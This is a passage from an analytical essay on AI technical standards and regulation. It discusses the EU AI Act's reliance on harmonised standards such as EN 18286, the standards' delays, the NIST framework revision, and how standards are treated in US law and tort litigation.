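The Act settles whose harm counts, but not how much harm is too much. It requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no level. Unless a harmonised standard sets one, the provider largely makes that judgement. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* covers risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", which is broad enough to fit either side of the dispute. It also leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk.

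### Yoo's case for standards as coordination

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the debate has focused too much on harm. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) argues that standards make it possible for companies to divide the work of providing an AI system. One company may collect the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it for hospitals, and a fourth sell it. Standards establish which company handles what and give each a way to check the others' work. The alternative is for a single company to provide the entire system.

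Yoo's proposals are more demanding than many existing AI standards. They include performance requirements, which would probably differ by industry, along with disclosure of training data and testing methods. Disclosure could help with bias. A model barred from using race can often reconstruct it from correlated information, and a company adapting the model can't guard against this without knowing something about the training data.

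Yoo also wants standards to set out what level of risk the provider considers acceptable. A system that is 99.999% accurate still makes a mistake about once in 100,000 uses, so Yoo rejects zero risk as a benchmark and would compare a driverless car with a competent human driver. That baseline is sensible, but it also involves a value choice, because a car that kills fewer people overall might kill more cyclists, and the comparison doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. The provider's view of acceptable risk is useful to its business customers, but cyclists have had no say in it.

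According to Yoo, coordination should also reduce bias and improve safety, because no company in the chain wants to deploy a system that performs poorly, and the company that sells the final product bears the most liability. This argument is convincing when the customer suffers from the fault, as a hospital does when it buys a poor diagnostic tool. It is less convincing for hiring, where the customer is the employer. The people the tool wrongly rejects may never learn that it was used, and liability helps them only if they find out and can prove they were wrongly rejected.

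Roberts and Ziosi's findings also count against Yoo's view. They argue that companies need little encouragement to adopt standards that make products work together, but that most AI standards deal with harm to others, and companies usually need outside pressure to adopt those. Their interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standard-setting. If those developers badly needed the formal bodies in order to coordinate, they would probably have taken part.

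Yoo admits that standard-setting is vulnerable to industry capture and races to the bottom, but says government regulation has the same problems. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue at greater length that voluntary standards, written through open processes with many kinds of participants, are the most promising "second-best" form of AI governance. The comparison with government is fair, but Yoo's claim that private standards have generally been better than government ones rests on a 1986 study of compatibility standards in broadcasting and a 2001 book on high-technology industries where products become more useful as more people adopt them. Neither shows that companies are good at setting standards to protect outsiders. JTC 21 also largely lacks the openness that Mueller and Yoo call for.

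### Can a standard survive its politics?

Standards appeal to policymakers partly because they seem to offer ready-made safeguards without the burden of legislation and without taking sides. In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) uses one example each from the EU, China and the United States to argue that this neutrality is an illusion. The people who write standards work inside particular institutions, under political and economic pressure, and make value choices as they write.

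Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that standards are useful as an alternative to law partly because they seem to offer one best method that works everywhere. Admitting that they are political may make them less useful as an alternative, but hiding the politics would mislead the people who have to live with them.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviews give this worry some support. Their interviewees linked standards bodies' good reputation among governments and industry to the bodies' established technocratic procedures. A body that openly voted on what fairness means might lose some of that reputation.

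Timmermans and Epstein's review suggests that the dilemma is less general than it sounds. They describe the objectivity of standards as one of several "hard won victories" that opponents can still contest. The American rules on including women and minorities in medical research came from an open political campaign and still changed how researchers worked, although those rules were mandatory. Railway companies had a different reason to accept a standard gauge, because each gained from using the same gauge as the others, whatever it thought of the committee.

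So the damage probably depends on why people follow a standard. Companies would still have a reason to follow EN 18286 after a good deal of criticism, because it gives them a legal advantage in the EU. Criticism does more harm to a voluntary standard that people follow mainly because experts consider it best practice. Solow-Niederman's point is also strongest across borders, where the EU's legal backing doesn't apply and a country may reject another's idea of fairness. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* covers events only up to April 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act.

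### The revision of NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a good test of this dilemma because it is voluntary and owes much of its authority to how NIST wrote it. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

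NIST has been slow to follow the instruction. In July 2026, the core text online still listed workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility as priorities for organisations managing AI risks. In August, NIST said a revised version was still in progress, and it does not seem to have published one by early December, more than 16 months after the instruction.

The original wording was a value choice, and so is removing it. If it is deleted, a company could still consult a diverse team about the risks of its hiring tool, but the framework would no longer prompt it to. It is unclear how far the revision will go. The instruction doesn't mention bias or fairness by name, and the framework separately lists managing harmful bias as a feature of trustworthy AI. NIST could therefore delete a few phrases or rewrite much of the framework's text on discrimination. If companies and foreign governments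 keep using the framework after an openly political revision, Solow-Niederman's dilemma will look less serious.

Politics has already changed NIST's vocabulary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft terminology of attacks on "SI systems", which it hopes will give other standards a "common language". ISO/IEC 22989 still uses the term "artificial intelligence", so an international committee that borrows from the draft will have to change the wording.

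## What happens when AI standards are put to use?

Timmermans and Epstein observe that users need a reason to adopt a standard. In the EU, AI companies have a legal reason to adopt EN 18286, the European quality-management standard. It is voluntary, but since its citation in October 2026, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the parts of the AI Act it covers.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

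The EU has left the technical details of its product laws to standards since 1985. The European Commission described the steps in its reply to the Ombudsman. The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the European standards bodies. A committee, in this case JTC 21, drafts the standard, and the Commission checks the finished text against the request and the law. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

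The Commission uses a list of criteria agreed with CEN-CENELEC for these checks. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These criteria are demanding for an AI standard. A standard that let an employer pick its own measure of fairness and write down the reason would arguably fail the first one. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

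A company can ignore a cited standard and show compliance another way, but it then has to build the case itself. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the Act doesn't require an outside audit. The provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration, which a national authority may inspect later. ISO 9000 at least depended on auditors, whereas the presumption of compliance under the Act may rest on the provider's own judgement that it followed the standard.

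### Two court rulings

Private organisations write and sell harmonised standards, yet authorities rely on them to apply the law. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this odd status in two important cases.

*James Elliott* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin that was damaged when pyrite in the stone fill beneath it swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard for such material. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference.

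The ruling made the Commission more careful. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, it revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. The extra care may have slowed citation. In *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE blames significant delays on the changes after *James Elliott* and on new requirements in the Commission's handbook. Its members benefit from quick citation, but it's plausible that officials take longer over a text that will become part of the law.

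*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after the Commission refused two non-profit organisations' request for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the standards prevailed because they were part of EU law.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that the ruling doesn't cover drafts. On that reading, anyone has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October 2026, but a job applicants' group could read it for free only after the committee had finished work on it.

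### A law waiting for its standards

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission updated its request in June 2025, extending the deadline to August, and they missed that too. These dates come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), last updated in October 2026.

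The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply after a transition period, which would have started once standards or equivalent specifications were available, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains. The rules for stand-alone systems would have applied by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

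Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

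The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the aim was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. But the Act never made compliance depend on a standard. Lawmakers could have kept the original date and let companies work out how to comply, though with higher costs and more uncertainty. Instead, job applicants and borrowers have to wait another 16 months for these protections.

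The committee's pace would have mattered even more under the Commission's version. Until the final date, any slowdown in drafting would have helped a company that wanted to delay its obligations. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 looks like a real disagreement. Fixed dates are still the safer choice, though companies that have seen one postponement may hope for another.

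In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act is too demanding of companies, but supporters of the Act also have reason to worry about the new timetable. On 21 October 2026, according to EPRS, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that had appeared, and the first deadline was little more than 13 months away. A company selling a hiring tool had no cited standard for the tool's accuracy or for the data behind it.

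Timmermans and Epstein's idea of a script applies to the AI Act as well as to the standards. The Act assumes that a company can look up a detailed technical rule for each vague legal requirement. Because most of those rules didn't exist, lawmakers changed the timetable.

### Why general-purpose models have a code instead

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. It instead points companies to a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025.

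Under the Act, a company may use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to such a standard. But the Code carries no presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for cited harmonised standards. The Code also did not go through the same procedure as those standards.

In a dispute, a developer that follows the Code has evidence in its favour, but the Commission can find it insufficient. If the developer followed a cited standard, the Commission would have to start by presuming that it complied. The Code gives developers less certainty, but its weaker legal effect may suit a field where models and tests change every few months. A presumption based on 2025 tests would probably protect some developers whose newer models need different tests.

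### The Commission's plan to speed things up

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that on Tuesday 6 October 2026 the Commission announced a proposal to replace the 2012 standardisation regulation and change how Europe makes standards. Under the main measures listed in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission would set clearer deadlines, make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and let companies rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared. Other standards organisations could contribute when the work is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

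EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation, less than the Commission's four-year average, but the AI Act still had to be delayed. The two periods may not be strictly comparable, since the Commission's average may start from a different point. Still, the comparison suggests that lawmakers set a timetable for AI that the European standards system rarely meets.

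The proposal also clarifies the use of "common specifications" as a fallback. These are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, already lets the Commission adopt them when, for example, a requested standard is late or doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is about to be cited.

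The Commission could have fallen back on common specifications for AI, but it didn't. In February 2026, with both deadlines long past, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt them, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it valued the consensus that standards represent, and suggested filling the gaps with guidance. Clearer deadlines will put little pressure on the drafters if the Commission remains so reluctant to adopt common specifications instead.

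If the Commission used the fallback more often, it would gain power over the private bodies. In their response to an earlier Commission strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) argued that common specifications should be exceptional because they can be less transparent and are less likely to reflect the views of all the independent experts. Their argument about expertise is serious, but their argument about transparency is weaker because their own AI committee keeps its members' names and drafts confidential. CEN and CENELEC also support faster standards but fear that parts of the new proposal would fragment the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026).

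In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer group BEUC opposes delegating lawmaking to standards bodies and says they should not define ethical values or fundamental rights. Common specifications would at least come from the Commission, which answers to Parliament. But the Commission would need technical help to write them, and might well get it from the same companies.

In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, adds the practical difficulty that nobody has resolved the copyright questions. A specification that borrows from an ISO standard may contain text that ISO sells.

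Opening the work to other standards organisations would shift power from one group of private drafters to another. Adach (2026), writing for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the prospect because open-source communities would find it easier to take part. An industry consortium might also benefit, and might work faster than JTC 21 because fewer people would have to agree. The proposal includes stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Small-business groups want those duties to go further, as they said on 3 December in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

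Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the standards that companies need by December 2027.

### Does certification change anything?

Outside the EU's legal system, a company can show that it follows a standard by getting a certificate. ISO doesn't issue certificates, so a company that wants one for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, pays a private certification body to audit it. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that do these audits.

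The auditor looks at how the company manages its AI, so a certificate doesn't establish that a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly. It also doesn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

It is still unclear whether certified companies build or use AI any differently. Many of the Japanese firms that Cornelia Storz studied complied with ISO 9000 only on paper, but this does not show that companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 do the same. The incentives are similar, because the company pays its own auditor and can advertise the result. But a company new to AI may have no procedures for it, and the audit may force it to create some.

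To test whether certification changes what companies do, researchers could follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones over several years. They would check whether the certified ones more often changed or cancelled an AI project after assessing its risks. Counting certificates can't answer the question, as the ISO 9000 case showed. Researchers have had little time for such a comparison because ISO/IEC 42001 came out only in December 2023.

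Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, measure how AI standards in general affect companies' investment and market value. Standards and investment could rise together simply because a growing industry produces both. To get around this, the paper uses the rotation of countries through the UN Security Council. Canayaz and Wang found that when the temporary members change, the number of AI standards from committees run by the permanent members also changes. They treat these changes as close to random and compare what companies do afterwards.

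In the study, technical standards generally raised companies' spending. When the number of machine-learning standards rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the number typically varies), capital spending rose by 0.22 standard deviations. The same increase in privacy standards lowered research and development spending by 0.61 standard deviations. This suggests that companies take some of these standards seriously, though a fall in research spending doesn't show that privacy improved.

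The method also assumes that the rotation affects companies' investment only through AI standards, which is doubtful. Countries that join the Security Council receive more foreign aid, and the politics behind that aid could affect trade and investment too. The paper dates from April 2024, so it could hardly have detected any effect of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Standards in American law

A US state legislature can give a voluntary framework legal weight by naming it in a statute, although the United States has no counterpart to citation in the Official Journal. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires companies that use high-risk AI to run a reasonable risk-management programme, and names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. It also offers a defence to a company that finds and fixes a violation while otherwise following one of them. Colorado postponed the law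 before it took effect. Texas passed a law in 2025 with a similar defence, which refers to NIST's companion guide for generative AI.

The same standard can have different legal effects. ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for the quality-management rules of the EU's AI Act, but in the 2024 text of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, it helps define reasonable conduct. That text also refers to the "latest version" of NIST's framework. If NIST completes the revision that the White House ordered, the law's benchmark would change without a vote in the state legislature.

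Standards also matter in injury lawsuits. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American cases about technologies from railways to medical devices. Following a standard was almost never enough for a defendant to win, and breaking one was rarely enough to lose. Courts treated standards mainly as evidence. They asked whether the standard applied to the defendant and the risk in question, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert had presented it.

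American courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard of care. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be at least as cautious with AI standards, which have appeared before engineers have agreed on good practice or learned much from accidents. Suppose parents sue the developer of a chatbot after their child comes to harm. Their expert could cite a standard to show that a safeguard was feasible, and the developer could offer its compliance as evidence of care, but neither would decide the case. This forecast is based on older technologies and a fairly small number of reported cases,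 and disputes that settle early often leave no published decision. A statute can also give a standard more weight in court, as Colorado's does.

The contrast with Europe is smaller than the presumption of conformity suggests. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish law. A company that follows EN 18286 has an advantage with the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but a customer could probably still sue it and win.
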